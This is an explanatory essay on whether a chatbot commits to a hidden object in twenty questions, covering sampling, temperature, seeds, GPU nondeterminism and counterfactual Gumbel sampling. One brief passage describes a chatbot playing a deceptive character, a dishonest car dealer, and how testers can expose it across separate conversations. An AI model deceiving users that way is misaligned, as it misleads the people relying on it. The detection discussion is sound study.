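# Does a Chatbot's Determinism or Disposition Count as Commitment? Objections to the Twenty-Questions Argument

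## The twenty-questions argument and how a chatbot picks its words

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, imagined a chatbot as the answerer and argued that it never settles on an object. On their account, the chatbot gives answers that are consistent with one another, and when the guesser gives up, it names an object that fits them. A user who regenerates that last reply will sometimes get a different object.

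Murray Shanahan was then at DeepMind and Imperial College London, and Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds were at the research group Eleuther AI. Their main subject was the characters that chatbots play. People talk to a chatbot as though one particular individual were answering, and the three researchers thought this was as mistaken as supposing that the chatbot in the game has already chosen a secret object. Whether the game supports that conclusion depends on what counts as having chosen something and on how a chatbot turns a conversation into words.

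### From a conversation to the next word

The core of a chatbot is a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The text it takes in is called the context. In a chat, the context contains the operator's opening instructions, which the user usually does not see, and everything the user and the chatbot have written so far. To write a reply, the software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. The network's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same throughout.

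Suppose the chatbot has answered that its object is man-made, is a musical instrument and has strings, and the guesser gives up. The reply so far reads "I was thinking of a", and the next token will name the object. The network first gives each candidate token a raw score, called a logit. Suppose there are only three candidates, with scores of 1.61 for "piano", 1.10 for "violin" and 0.69 for "guitar". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, which gives roughly 5, 3 and 2, and divides each result by their total of 10. "Piano" has a probability of 50%, "violin" 30% and "guitar" 20%.

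Once the network has produced this distribution, a separate step called decoding picks a token from it. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, here "piano". As Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a standard textbook, greedy decoding is deterministic, so the same model with the same context always produces the same string. They add that practitioners mostly avoid it with large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. The usual alternative is random sampling, which picks tokens according to their probabilities. Here it would pick "piano" half the time, "violin" three times in ten and "guitar" twice in ten.

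Plain random sampling can also go wrong, because a real vocabulary contains many improbable tokens. Each is rare, but together they come up often enough to produce strange sentences. One remedy is a setting called temperature. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores and makes the leading token more likely, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. The effect on the three instruments is as follows.

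| Temperature | piano | violin | guitar | Chance that two separate draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% | 65% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula for the distribution divides by the temperature, which therefore can't be zero, so "temperature zero" is a conventional name for greedy decoding, the limit that the distribution approaches as the temperature falls. The last column matters most for the game because it gives the chance that a chatbot that has just named one instrument would name a different one if it repeated the choice of token. That chance falls from about two in three to zero as the temperature is lowered, although the conversation and the network are the same in every row.

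Even the random draws are generally not fully random, because the computer calculates them with a formula that turns a starting number, the random seed, into a long, irregular-looking series of numbers. In the example, the software could draw a number between 0 and 1 and choose "piano" if it falls below 0.5, "violin" if it falls between 0.5 and 0.8, and "guitar" otherwise. A seed whose first draw is 0.62 gives "violin", and does so again on every rerun from the same point with the same settings. Another seed might start with 0.17 and give "piano".

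Some companies let their customers set the seed. The model developer Cohere tells users that the same seed in consecutive requests will yield the same tokens, but warns that later updates to the model may break the match. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide gives similar advice and the same kind of warning. On some newer models, users cannot change the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature a user sends, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, says the temperature of its kimi-k2.6 model cannot be modified. Users of such models cannot switch to greedy decoding, though the companies running them presumably could.

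### What later words can draw on

If a chatbot did choose an object at the start of the game, something would have to carry that choice forward to the later answers. The obvious candidate is the text in the context, but in an ordinary game that text doesn't name the object. It contains only the instruction to think of one and a reply such as "Ready, ask away."

Cached activations are another, less visible carrier. Current language models are transformers, which process each token using internal values that the network computed for earlier tokens. In each layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for a token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with each earlier token's key, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it mixes into the result. *Transformers*, a chapter of the same textbook, explains that the software stores the old keys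 and values in memory because recomputing them for every new token would waste time. Engineers call this store the KV cache, and its contents are the cached activations.

Cached activations can hold more than a reader could find in the text. When the network processes the words "think of an object", the resulting values might be biased towards pianos, and that bias could influence every later answer. But the text and the weights determine these values, so they are not an independent memory. The network would compute the same values, apart from small rounding differences, if it processed the whole conversation from scratch. An earlier random draw affects them only through the token it selected.

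So when a user regenerates the final reply, the conversation up to that reply, the weights and the cached activations are the same as the first time. Only the random draws differ, so if the chatbot says "piano" on one run and "violin" on the next, the draws caused the difference.

### The argument step by step

The preprint of May 2023 gives the argument in a few paragraphs, and Shanahan and colleagues published the paper in *Nature* that November. In the preprint's words, the chatbot will not "randomly select an object and commit to it" when a user tells it to think of one. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning runs like this:

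1. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object without saying what it is. The chatbot answers a series of yes-or-no questions and, when the user gives up, names an object that fits every answer.
2. If the user has that last reply regenerated, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object, which also fits every answer.
3. If the chatbot had settled on an object at the start, the regenerated reply would have named the same object again.
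4. Therefore the chatbot did not settle on an object at the start.

If the premises hold, the conclusion follows, even for games in which nobody presses the button, because the chatbot could have named something else in those games too. Shanahan and colleagues replace the chosen object with what they call a superposition, a word they borrow from physics for the set of all objects that fit the answers so far. Each new answer shrinks the set. After "it has strings", the set still includes the piano, the violin and the guitar. If the guesser then asks whether a person could carry the object under one arm, a "yes" removes the piano, and a "no" removes the violin and probably the guitar.

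The premise about regeneration is an empirical claim, but the preprint gives no count of trials. It says that the chatbot will sometimes name another object because it generates the object on the fly. That prediction is reasonable given how sampling works, but it assumes on-the-fly generation, which the argument is meant to establish. The change of object counts as evidence only if people observe it, and anyone with a regenerate button can look for it.

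If the chatbot names a different object when its reply is regenerated, that is evidence against an early choice, but naming the same object again is hardly evidence for one. Suppose the earlier answers rule out everything but a piano. The regenerated reply will then name a piano nearly every time, whether or not the chatbot chose one at the start. Finding out whether it did takes another method, such as copying the conversation at an early point and asking each copy different questions.

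Shanahan and colleagues also use regeneration to sort chatbots' false statements, and the same asymmetry appears there. They say a chatbot that is making things up will give widely varying replies when a user regenerates its answer many times. One whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup will keep naming France as champions, because that is the information in its weights. A chatbot playing a deceptive character may be just as consistent, so they suggest catching it by asking in different contexts. Their example is a dishonest car dealer facing one buyer who knows a car's mileage and another who knows its age. The dealer has to lie to each about a different thing, so someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can expose the lie.

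The premise that an early choice would show up again on regeneration also depends on the unstated assumption that the final reply reports whatever the chatbot chose. A person who had settled on a piano might still say "violin" when asked a second time, out of mischief or a bad memory. The assumption seems fair for a chatbot whose training gives it every reason to play the game properly.

### From a secret object to a character

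Shanahan and colleagues use the game as an analogy, in which the secret object corresponds to the character a chatbot plays in a conversation. A chatbot that has been cheerful and helpful for ten exchanges has ruled out many characters, much as "it has strings" rules out many objects, but many other characters would have said exactly the same things. They argue that the chatbot is no more committed to one of these characters than it was to the piano. They compare it to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied a part. On this view, the model is a simulator that can produce many characters, or simulacra, an idea they credit to "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus.

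This is a bigger claim than the one about the game, and it depends on the analogy holding. An object in twenty questions is a definite thing that a reply can name. A character is a bundle of traits, most of which never come up, and human characters also have vague boundaries. Regenerating a reply might produce a ruder answer without making it clear whether it came from a second character or from the same one in a worse mood.

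Shanahan has kept to this view. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) says that a chatbot plays a whole set of characters consistent with the conversation so far, and he attributes this to the randomness of sampling. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) again describes a distribution over possible characters, and says the user can return to an earlier point in a conversation and take it in another direction. He limits this discussion to systems without reasoning, tool use or memory between conversations, which excludes much of what people now use.

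### What the authors concede

According to a footnote in the 2023 preprint, a chatbot's failure to commit to an object is "easily overcome". The chatbot could write the object's name in an internal monologue hidden from the user, or put it in the visible conversation in coded form. Either would be a stored commitment, a choice written somewhere the model can later read. The argument is therefore about a chatbot that has made no such note, and it does not apply as it stands to one that reasons in hidden text before it replies.

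Shanahan and colleagues also do not claim that the network explicitly represents a set of objects or characters, "whether in superposition or otherwise", and they say there is no need to take a stance on the matter. They want a vocabulary that describes a chatbot's behaviour well and stays true to how the system works. This modest position is in slight tension with the flat statement that the chatbot never commits to an object. If nobody has taken a view on what the cached activations contain, the case against an early choice has to rest on behaviour alone.

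Their stated focus is the base model, a network trained only to predict text, before any further training on human preferences. They treat it throughout as something that people sample at random, and say it is unclear how further training affects their picture. Yet their example uses ChatGPT, which has had that training. This could well matter to the regeneration test, because further training may put so much probability on one object that the answer rarely changes.

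Objectors can challenge the argument in three ways. First, random sampling is optional, and with greedy decoding or a fixed random seed the regenerated reply would name the same object as before. Second, "thought of" may not mean "stored", since a network might have a standing tendency to answer as if about one object without any record of that object. Third, humans may be no different from chatbots, a possibility the preprint partly concedes when it says the chatbot does not commit to an object "as a human would (or should)".

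## The determinism objection: greedy decoding or a fixed seed settles every answer in advance

The twenty-questions argument depends on the regenerated reply naming a different object at least some of the time. With greedy decoding, this should never happen, because a chatbot that said "piano" will say "piano" again however often the user regenerates the reply. Turning off random sampling therefore seems to remove the evidence for the argument.

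The objection concerns the network itself as well as its settings. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, calls it imprecise to describe a language model as inherently random, because the same network can run with or without random sampling. Some training methods inject randomness into the network itself, but software normally turns them off after training. *Aside*, a post on Freethought Blogs, reports that a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI gave the same output at temperature zero with two different seeds.

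On this view, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds attributed to the network a behavior that the sampler produces, the sampler being the software that makes the random draws. Without the sampler, the conversation so far determines every answer, including the object that the chatbot will name at the end. An objector can conclude modestly that a change of object on regeneration is no evidence against an early choice, or more boldly that the chatbot did commit to an object, since it could not have named any other.

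### The exchange about "Ready"

The bolder conclusion appeared online about three months before the preprint. On 19 February 2023, in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word*, Bill Benzon objected to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's remark that ChatGPT writes one word at a time without a global plan. Benzon thought that the general course of a story is already in place when ChatGPT begins it. He also posted the piece to LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety.

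One commenter in that conversation, rif a. saurous, proposed a test case much like twenty questions (*All of rif a. saurous's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong). A user tells ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100, reply only "Ready", and then answer yes-or-no questions about the number. The commenter thought that ChatGPT would not yet have chosen a number when "Ready" appeared. The number would emerge during the questioning, and different questions could lead to different numbers even with the same random seed.

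Another participant, JBlack, agreed, and thought even a more capable model would almost certainly not choose a number at "Ready", "even with temperature zero". rif a. saurous then changed the set-up so that the model writes both the questions and the answers. Nobody types anything after the opening instruction, but random sampling can change the questions from run to run. On whether the model has chosen a number in this version, JBlack answered, "Chosen a number: no (though it does at temperature zero)."

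JBlack's two seemingly opposite replies about temperature zero concern different games. Suppose the model plays both sides with greedy decoding. After "Ready", the most probable continuation is some question, say "Is it greater than 50?" The software adds that question to the context, and the most probable continuation of the longer text is "Yes". More questions and answers follow until the reveal, "It was 73". Each step has one possible outcome and there is no outside input, so only one conversation can follow "Ready". Someone with a copy of the model could run it ahead and learn that the number would be 73 before the first question appeared in the original game.

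A human questioner removes that guarantee, because the person might begin by asking whether the number is odd, and the model would then be continuing a different text. Greedy decoding still gives one answer for each possible conversation, but those answers need not all fit the same number. JBlack made a similar distinction about stories. A model that writes a whole story in one go receives no further input, but if a user supplies new prompts between instalments, there is little sense in which the model has a plan.

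JBlack's exception for temperature zero could also cover random sampling with a fixed seed. If the model plays both sides and the software starts from a fixed seed, only one conversation can follow "Ready". A fixed seed therefore gives the objector any support that greedy decoding does when the model talks to itself.

A third participant, Max Loh, thought the question unscientific and compared it to arguments about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that act like people but have no experience. Loh argued that as long as the model's responses are correct, nobody can prove that it did or did not have a number at "Ready". Loh is right about a single game, where the only evidence is one series of answers and one reveal. But someone could get more evidence by copying the conversation at "Ready" and putting different questions to each copy, an experiment that rif a. saurous had already described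 as possible, though not trivial to run.

### How a seed repeats a draw

A toy random number generator goes through the same steps as the ones in real software, but with a simpler formula. It multiplies a seed from 0 to 99 by 21, adds 17 and keeps the last two digits of the result. Those digits, placed after a decimal point, are the first draw. The generator then repeats the steps on those two digits to get the next draw. A seed of 78 gives 1,655, so the first draw is 0.55. The next two are 0.72 and 0.29.

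Suppose a game has reached the reveal, and the network gives "apple" a probability of 0.5, "pear" 0.3 and "plum" 0.2. According to Hydari and Iqbal, the software turns a draw into a token by adding up the probabilities one at a time and stopping at the first token whose running total exceeds the draw. Here the running totals are 0.5 after "apple", 0.8 after "pear" and 1 after "plum". The draw of 0.55 is above the first total and below the second, so the chatbot answers "pear". Every time the user regenerates the reply with the seed still at 78, the generator starts over and produces 0.55 again, so the answer is "pear" again.

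This works only if the software restarts the series from the seed for each regeneration. If it continued the series instead, the first regeneration would use 0.72, which also gives "pear", and the second would use 0.29, which gives "apple".

A longer reply needs a draw for every token, but it still repeats. Two runs that begin with the same context and the same generator state pick the same first token. Their contexts then still match, and both generators have advanced by one draw, so they pick the same second token, and so on to the end. Hydari and Iqbal's demonstration uses two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small, old model. Each copy samples from its fifty most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.8 and has its own generator, but both generators start from the seed 12345. Under the specified conditions, the two copies should write identical text.

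The objector is right that random sampling can be perfectly repeatable, but in the fruit example it matters which repeatable setting the user picks.

| Setting | First draw | Object on every regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | none | apple |
| Seed 77 | 0.34 | apple |
| Seed 78 | 0.55 | pear |
| Seed 80 | 0.97 | plum |

All four settings are deterministic and use the same network and conversation, yet they produce three different objects. Of the toy generator's hundred possible seeds, 50 give "apple", 30 give "pear" and 20 give "plum".

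This is a problem for anyone who bases the bolder conclusion on a fixed seed. If the sampler's randomness is not part of the network, neither is the seed, and a seed that always produces a pear is weak evidence of what the network had settled on. If the objector replies that "the chatbot" means the network together with its sampler and seed, then the variation the sampler introduces also belongs to the chatbot, and Shanahan and colleagues were entitled to count it.

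Greedy decoding needs no seed, but it is still a rule that somebody adds to the network. Software that always took the second most probable token would be just as deterministic, and it would name the pear. *Aside* goes further and argues that someone free to choose the seed could in principle make a model write any text, provided that the network gave every token some probability. They could try seeds until the first token came out right, then the first two, and so on. The search would take absurdly long, but nothing in the network would prevent it.

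At the reveal, the network itself produces a list of probabilities, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Greedy decoding doesn't change that list. It only ignores everything below the top entry, and anyone whose software displays the probabilities can still read them all. *Aside* describes a run at temperature zero in which the sixteen most probable tokens were printed at each step. At one step the software chose "They", which had a probability of 59%, over "So" at 12% and "We" at 9%.

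A defender of the twenty-questions argument therefore doesn't need the regenerate button. If the network gives "pear" a probability of 0.3 when it has to name the object, the chatbot doesn't look like one that settled on an apple twenty questions earlier, whatever the temperature. The sampler can produce different answers only because the network spread probability across them. This seems the best reply to the modest conclusion, because greedy decoding then only hides the evidence that the chatbot hadn't settled on an object.

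### Temperature zero in practice

A user who chooses greedy decoding on a commercial service, by setting the temperature to zero, can send the same request twice and get two different replies. The fullest explanation is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines.

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so they have to round. A computer that kept three digits would add 23.4 to 1,230 and get 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Since each addition can lose digits, the order of the additions can affect the total. On a real computer, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The post's example program added the same eight numbers in many random orders and got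 102 different totals.

Rounding alone can't explain why two runs differ, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order rounds them the same way. Thinking Machines found that a graphics chip (GPU) repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gave results identical to the last bit. It also found that the operations a language model uses when it writes have no step that depends on which of the GPU's parallel processors finishes first. The differences therefore don't come from processors finishing in an unpredictable order and shuffling the additions, as many engineers had supposed.

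The order changes because a server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its additions differently depending on the size of the batch. If someone sends the same conversation at a quiet hour and again at a busy one, the calculations may be rounded differently. The server would produce exactly the same results if everyone sent the same requests again, but no single user can arrange that.

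In mixture-of-experts models, the batch can affect the output in another way. These models pass each token through only a few of their many specialised sub-networks, which a routing step selects. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the routing is calculated rather than random, so the same input in the same batch can take the same route every time. In a working service, however, the routing can interact with the make-up of the batch and with how the system balances its load.

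The resulting differences are small. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, report that greedy outputs change with the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version. They measured how much the probability of the leading token varied in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The average standard deviation was roughly 0.002 to 0.006 with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and below 0.001 with FP16, which keeps more digits in the same space.

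A shift of that size is too small to make "pear", at 0.3, more likely than "apple", at 0.5. It can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, as "a" and "some" were in one of the runs in *Aside*, at 29.5% and 29.2%. After one token has changed, the network is continuing a different text, and the replies can diverge further. The blogger had seen this when repeating a prompt at temperature zero gave the same result within a session but a different one the next day.

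Thinking Machines measured how common such drift is. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, a thousand times at temperature zero, generating a thousand tokens each time. They got 80 different replies, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". A regenerated reveal in twenty questions would probably vary much less, since it might be only a dozen tokens long and everything before it stays the same. For the revealed object to change, two objects would have to be almost equally likely.

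The company also fixed the problem by rewriting the low-level GPU routines, called kernels, for the three operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. With these batch-invariant kernels, all thousand replies about Feynman were identical. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, so its routing evidently added no randomness of its own in this test.

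The remedy makes models slower. Producing a thousand short replies from a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after the engineers had improved one of the kernels. Within weeks of this work, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving frameworks have begun to adopt batch-invariant kernels. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) accepts that engineers can make outputs identical to the last bit, with trade-offs, but argues against making models deterministic.

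Rounding can also occasionally change the answer that a fixed seed gives. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several models, GPUs and batch sizes and found that numerical variation barely affects probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. The probabilities of all three fruits fall in that range. If rounding moved the probability of "apple" from 0.5 to 0.504, a draw of 0.55 would still give "pear", but a draw of 0.502 would switch from "pear" to "apple".

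It would be odd if these engineering details decided whether a chatbot had thought of an object. If repeatability were enough for commitment, a company could give its chatbot a secret object by installing kernels that make its outputs repeatable, and heavy traffic on the old software could take the object away. Sceptics who doubt that the chatbot chose an object early should be equally reluctant to rely on these details. When the revealed object changes because another user's request was in the same batch, the change is no more informative about what happened at the start of the game than an unlucky draw from the sampler.

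The objector can still say that the server as a whole is deterministic, and Thinking Machines would agree. But the bolder conclusion then holds only if other people's requests count among the things that settle the object, and some of those people have not yet typed anything when the chatbot says "Ready".

### What regeneration cannot tell apart

The remaining evidence is the spread of probabilities at the reveal, which the defender of the twenty-questions argument took as a sign that the chatbot had chosen nothing. Its strength depends on how faithfully a chatbot that had made a choice would report that choice.

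Suppose a chatbot that has chosen an object would name it at the reveal with probability 0.95 and a single rival with probability 0.05. Two random draws would then name different objects about 9.5% of the time. A chatbot that had chosen nothing, and only worked out at the end which fruits fitted the answers, might name three fruits with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and two draws would differ 62% of the time. A change of object between two draws would therefore be between six and seven times as likely if the chatbot had chosen nothing. With greedy decoding, each chatbot would repeat its own answer every time, so the test could not distinguish them.

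The figure of 0.95 is only a guess, and we can't check it by regenerating the reveal. It seems reasonable for a chatbot that plays the game well, but a chatbot might play less well. An early bias towards apples in its cached activations could shape every answer it gives and still have so little effect at the reveal that the network gives "apple" 0.5, "pear" 0.3 and "plum" 0.2, the same probabilities as for the chatbot that chose nothing. Greedy decoding would then produce an apple from both chatbots, seed 78 would produce a pear from both, and with fresh draws both would change their object 62% of the time.

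Regeneration alone, however many times it is repeated, cannot distinguish a chatbot that never chose an object from one that did but whose sampler added noise at the reveal, because it measures only the probabilities at the point where the reply begins. But the more evenly those probabilities are spread, the more noise the objector has to assume, and at some point the assumption becomes hard to believe.

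## A determined answer is not yet a chosen object

Regenerating the reveal only repeats one question in one conversation. Somebody who wants to know whether the chatbot had an object at "Ready" can also go back to that point and ask a different question. The main reply to the determinism objection is that greedy decoding guarantees a single answer to each question asked there, but not that the answers to different questions are about the same object.

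### One object for every line of questioning

The bolder version of the determinism objection is that, because every line of questioning has one set of answers, one object must lie behind all of them. This doesn't follow, just as everyone having a mother doesn't mean that one person is everyone's mother. Both inferences switch the order of "every" and "one", which logicians call quantifiers, and this changes the claim.

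Take some point in a game, such as the moment after "Ready". Let *q* be any list of questions that could follow, including "What was it?", and let *P*<sub>q</sub>(*a*) be the probability that the chatbot responds to *q* with the answers *a*. Only the content of an answer counts, so "Yes" and "Yes, it does" are the same answer. Let *T*(*o*, *q*) be the true answers to *q* if the object is *o*.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
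|---|---|---|
| Determined answers | ∀*q* ∃*a*: *P*<sub>q</sub>(*a*) = 1 | For every line of questioning, there is one set of answers that the chatbot is certain to give. |
| Determined and consistent answers | ∀*q* ∃*o*: *P*<sub>q</sub>(*T*(*o*, *q*)) = 1 | For every line of questioning, there is some object that fits the answers the chatbot is certain to give. |
| Fixed object | ∃*o* ∀*q*: *P*<sub>q</sub>(*T*(*o*, *q*)) = 1 | There is one object that fits the chatbot's answers under every line of questioning. |

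The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". A chatbot that meets the last condition also meets the first two, but one that meets the first two can still fail the last.

Suppose the only possible objects are a cat, a dog, a trout and an eagle. On the first question of a game, the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, so greedy decoding always selects "yes". If the guesser first asks "Does it live in water?", the chatbot says yes, then denies that the animal has fur, and finally names the trout. If the guesser first asks "Does it have fur?", the chatbot says yes, then denies that the animal lives in water, and finally names the cat.

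Neither guesser would notice a problem. Each would get the same animal every time they replayed their game, and that animal would fit all the chatbot's answers in that game. But none of the four animals both has fur and lives in water, so none fits the answers in both conversations.

The contradiction can arise without a lean towards "yes". A network might treat the four animals as equally likely and answer accordingly. If the guesser starts by asking whether the animal is a cat, the network gives "no" a probability of 0.75, and greedy decoding picks "no". The same happens in three other copies of the conversation, where the guesser asks about the dog, the trout and the eagle, so the chatbot denies all four. The network's probabilities were sensible, but greedy decoding caused the contradiction by turning each 0.75 into a certain "no".

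In JBlack's exception, the model plays both sides at temperature zero, so only one line of questioning is possible and the last two conditions are equivalent.

A chatbot doesn't have to be deterministic to have a fixed object. If it had written "trout" in its hidden notes, it could choose the wording of each reply at random and still answer every question correctly for a trout.

### The same draw after a different question

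The seeded version of the objection has the same weakness. In the earlier fruit example, the network's probabilities at the reveal were 0.5 for "apple", 0.3 for "pear" and 0.2 for "plum". Seed 78 produced a first draw of 0.55, which selected "pear" every time.

Suppose the user goes back one step and asks another question before giving up, "Does it grow on trees?" The chatbot says yes, which is true of all three fruits. But the network now has a longer text to continue, so its probabilities shift a little, to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The draw of 0.55 falls below the first running total, which is now 0.6, so the chatbot names the apple.

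This harmless question would change the fruit for 15 of the toy generator's 100 seeds, from a pear to an apple for 10 of them and from a plum to a pear for 5. With the other 85, the user would see the same fruit both times and might conclude that the chatbot had stuck to its choice.

If the software continued one series of draws through the whole conversation, the extra "Yes" would use up the 0.55, and the reveal would get a different draw as well as different probabilities. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, point out more generally in a footnote that reusing a seed is not enough to reproduce the sampler's behaviour when the two texts have different numbers of tokens. A fair comparison has to match the random noise step by step.

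### Holding the noise constant

Matching the random draws would answer an objector who attributed a change of object to them. The usual method is the Gumbel-max trick, another way of picking a token at random. For each candidate token, the software draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. It adds that number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Each token's chance of being picked is exactly its original probability.

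All the randomness in this method comes from the added noise values, so a tester who saves them can reuse them after changing the conversation. The table applies the same set of noise values to the fruits before and after the extra question.

| Fruit | Noise | Total before the extra question | Total after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.10 | −0.69 + 0.10 = −0.59 | −0.51 + 0.10 = −0.41 |
| pear | 0.80 | −1.20 + 0.80 = −0.40 | −1.39 + 0.80 = −0.59 |
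| plum | 0.30 | −1.61 + 0.30 = −1.31 | −1.90 + 0.30 = −1.60 |

The pear wins before the question and the apple wins after it, with identical noise.

Chatzi and colleagues built this into two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary would take a lot of memory, so their software saves the state of the random number generator at each step and recalculates the noise when needed. In one demonstration, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who reaches a magical island and loses everything that mattered to her. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest with the same noise. The second sentence was identical, but the story then diverged, and it ended with Maeve reunited with a lost love. When they instead deleted "trusty" from the description of her ship, the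 story stayed the same until its last few words.

In a larger comparison, they had models answer 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots, then replaced one token in each answer and let the models continue. The new text stayed closer to the original when the noise was the same than when it was fresh. So part of what looks like a model sticking to its plan can come from the noise, and small changes to the text can still redirect the model even when the noise stays the same.

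Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, solved the related problem of finding noise that fits a text when nobody saved the original noise. Their algorithm draws noise values that could have produced the text, ensuring at each step that the token that appeared has a higher total than all its rivals. They then used that noise with an altered model to see what it would have written instead. In one test they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, and 54.6% of the rewritten sentences did so, while the rest still mentioned Paris. The experiments altered the network, not the conversation, but the same algorithm could draw noise that could have produced a finished game of twenty questions. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to adjust how closely new text resembles a reference text.

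If the object changes between two branches with matched noise, the different questions must have changed it. An object that stays the same is much weaker evidence of a choice, because the Gumbel method tends to repeat the first result. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. For example, if the model samples a token with a probability of 0.6 over one with 0.4, and a change in the text moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the model is certain to sample the same token again.

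Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, gives an extreme case with a thousand equally likely outcomes. In a chatbot version of this case, the chatbot has to name a number from 1 to 1,000, and its network gives each number the same probability. If the probabilities are also equal in the second branch, matched noise makes the chatbot name the same number again. A tester might think the chatbot had remembered its number, when the noise alone had determined it.

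Beckers objects, more basically, that samplers with identical probabilities can have different implications for what a model would have said. The fruit example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the chatbot has named the pear, and we want to know how likely it is that it would have named the apple after the extra question.

| How the software samples | Chance that the pear would have been an apple |
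|---|---|
| Same draw, running totals with apple listed first | 33% |
| Same draw, running totals with pear listed first | 17% |
| Same Gumbel noise | 18% |
| Fresh draw | 60% |

The network is the same in every row. In the first two, the answer depends on the order in which the software lists the tokens, which nobody would regard as part of what a chatbot has in mind. Beckers recommends the fresh draw, which means simply running the model on the other prompt. He gives the example of a model that takes its seed from the clock. If the exact noise matters, what the model would have said to another prompt on Tuesday differs from what it would have said on Wednesday, and he thinks nobody who asks what the model would have said means that.

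This dispute doesn't arise at temperature zero, because there is no noise to match. Both sides agree that running the other prompt then shows what the chatbot would have said.

### When the choice itself is random

The condition for a fixed object can be too strict when sampling is on. Suppose a tester copies a conversation just before the chatbot picks a fruit, and each copy then picks one at random and writes it in hidden notes. Some copies will pick an apple and others a pear or a plum. No single fruit fits all the copies, even though each copy made its choice before the first question.

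A weaker condition covers this case. There must be one set of probabilities *p* over the objects that explains how often each set of answers comes up, whichever questions the guesser asks:

∃*p* ∀*q* ∀*a*: *P*<sub>q</sub>(*a*) = the sum of *p*(*o*) over all objects *o* for which *T*(*o*, *q*) = *a*

Here too, a single assignment of probabilities to objects must hold for every possible series of questions, because a choice the chatbot has already made can't depend on what the guesser asks later. A fixed object is the special case in which one object has a probability of 1.

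To apply the test, suppose the tester makes 300 copies and asks each one question. Of the first hundred, 60 say yes to "Is it an apple?" Of the second hundred, 45 say yes to "Is it a pear?", and of the third, 25 say yes to "Is it a plum?" The rates are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.25, which add up to 1.3. If every copy held one fruit and answered truthfully, each rate would estimate the share of copies holding that fruit. No fruit is more than one of these, so the shares can't add up to more than 1. A total of 1.3 therefore means the copies can't all be truthfully reporting an earlier choice.

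Luck is an unlikely explanation because, with a hundred copies per question, the standard error of the total is about 0.08. With ten copies it would be about 0.26, and a total of 1.3 would be weak evidence.

Mistakes are a more serious worry. Suppose each copy has chosen one of the three fruits and always says yes to the right one, but also says yes to each wrong one 15% of the time. The expected total is then 1 + 2 × 0.15, which is also 1.3. With 31 possible objects, a false "yes" rate of 1% would give the same total. A tester who adds up rates over a long list therefore needs to know how often the chatbot makes this mistake, and could find out by giving it an object in writing and then asking about others.

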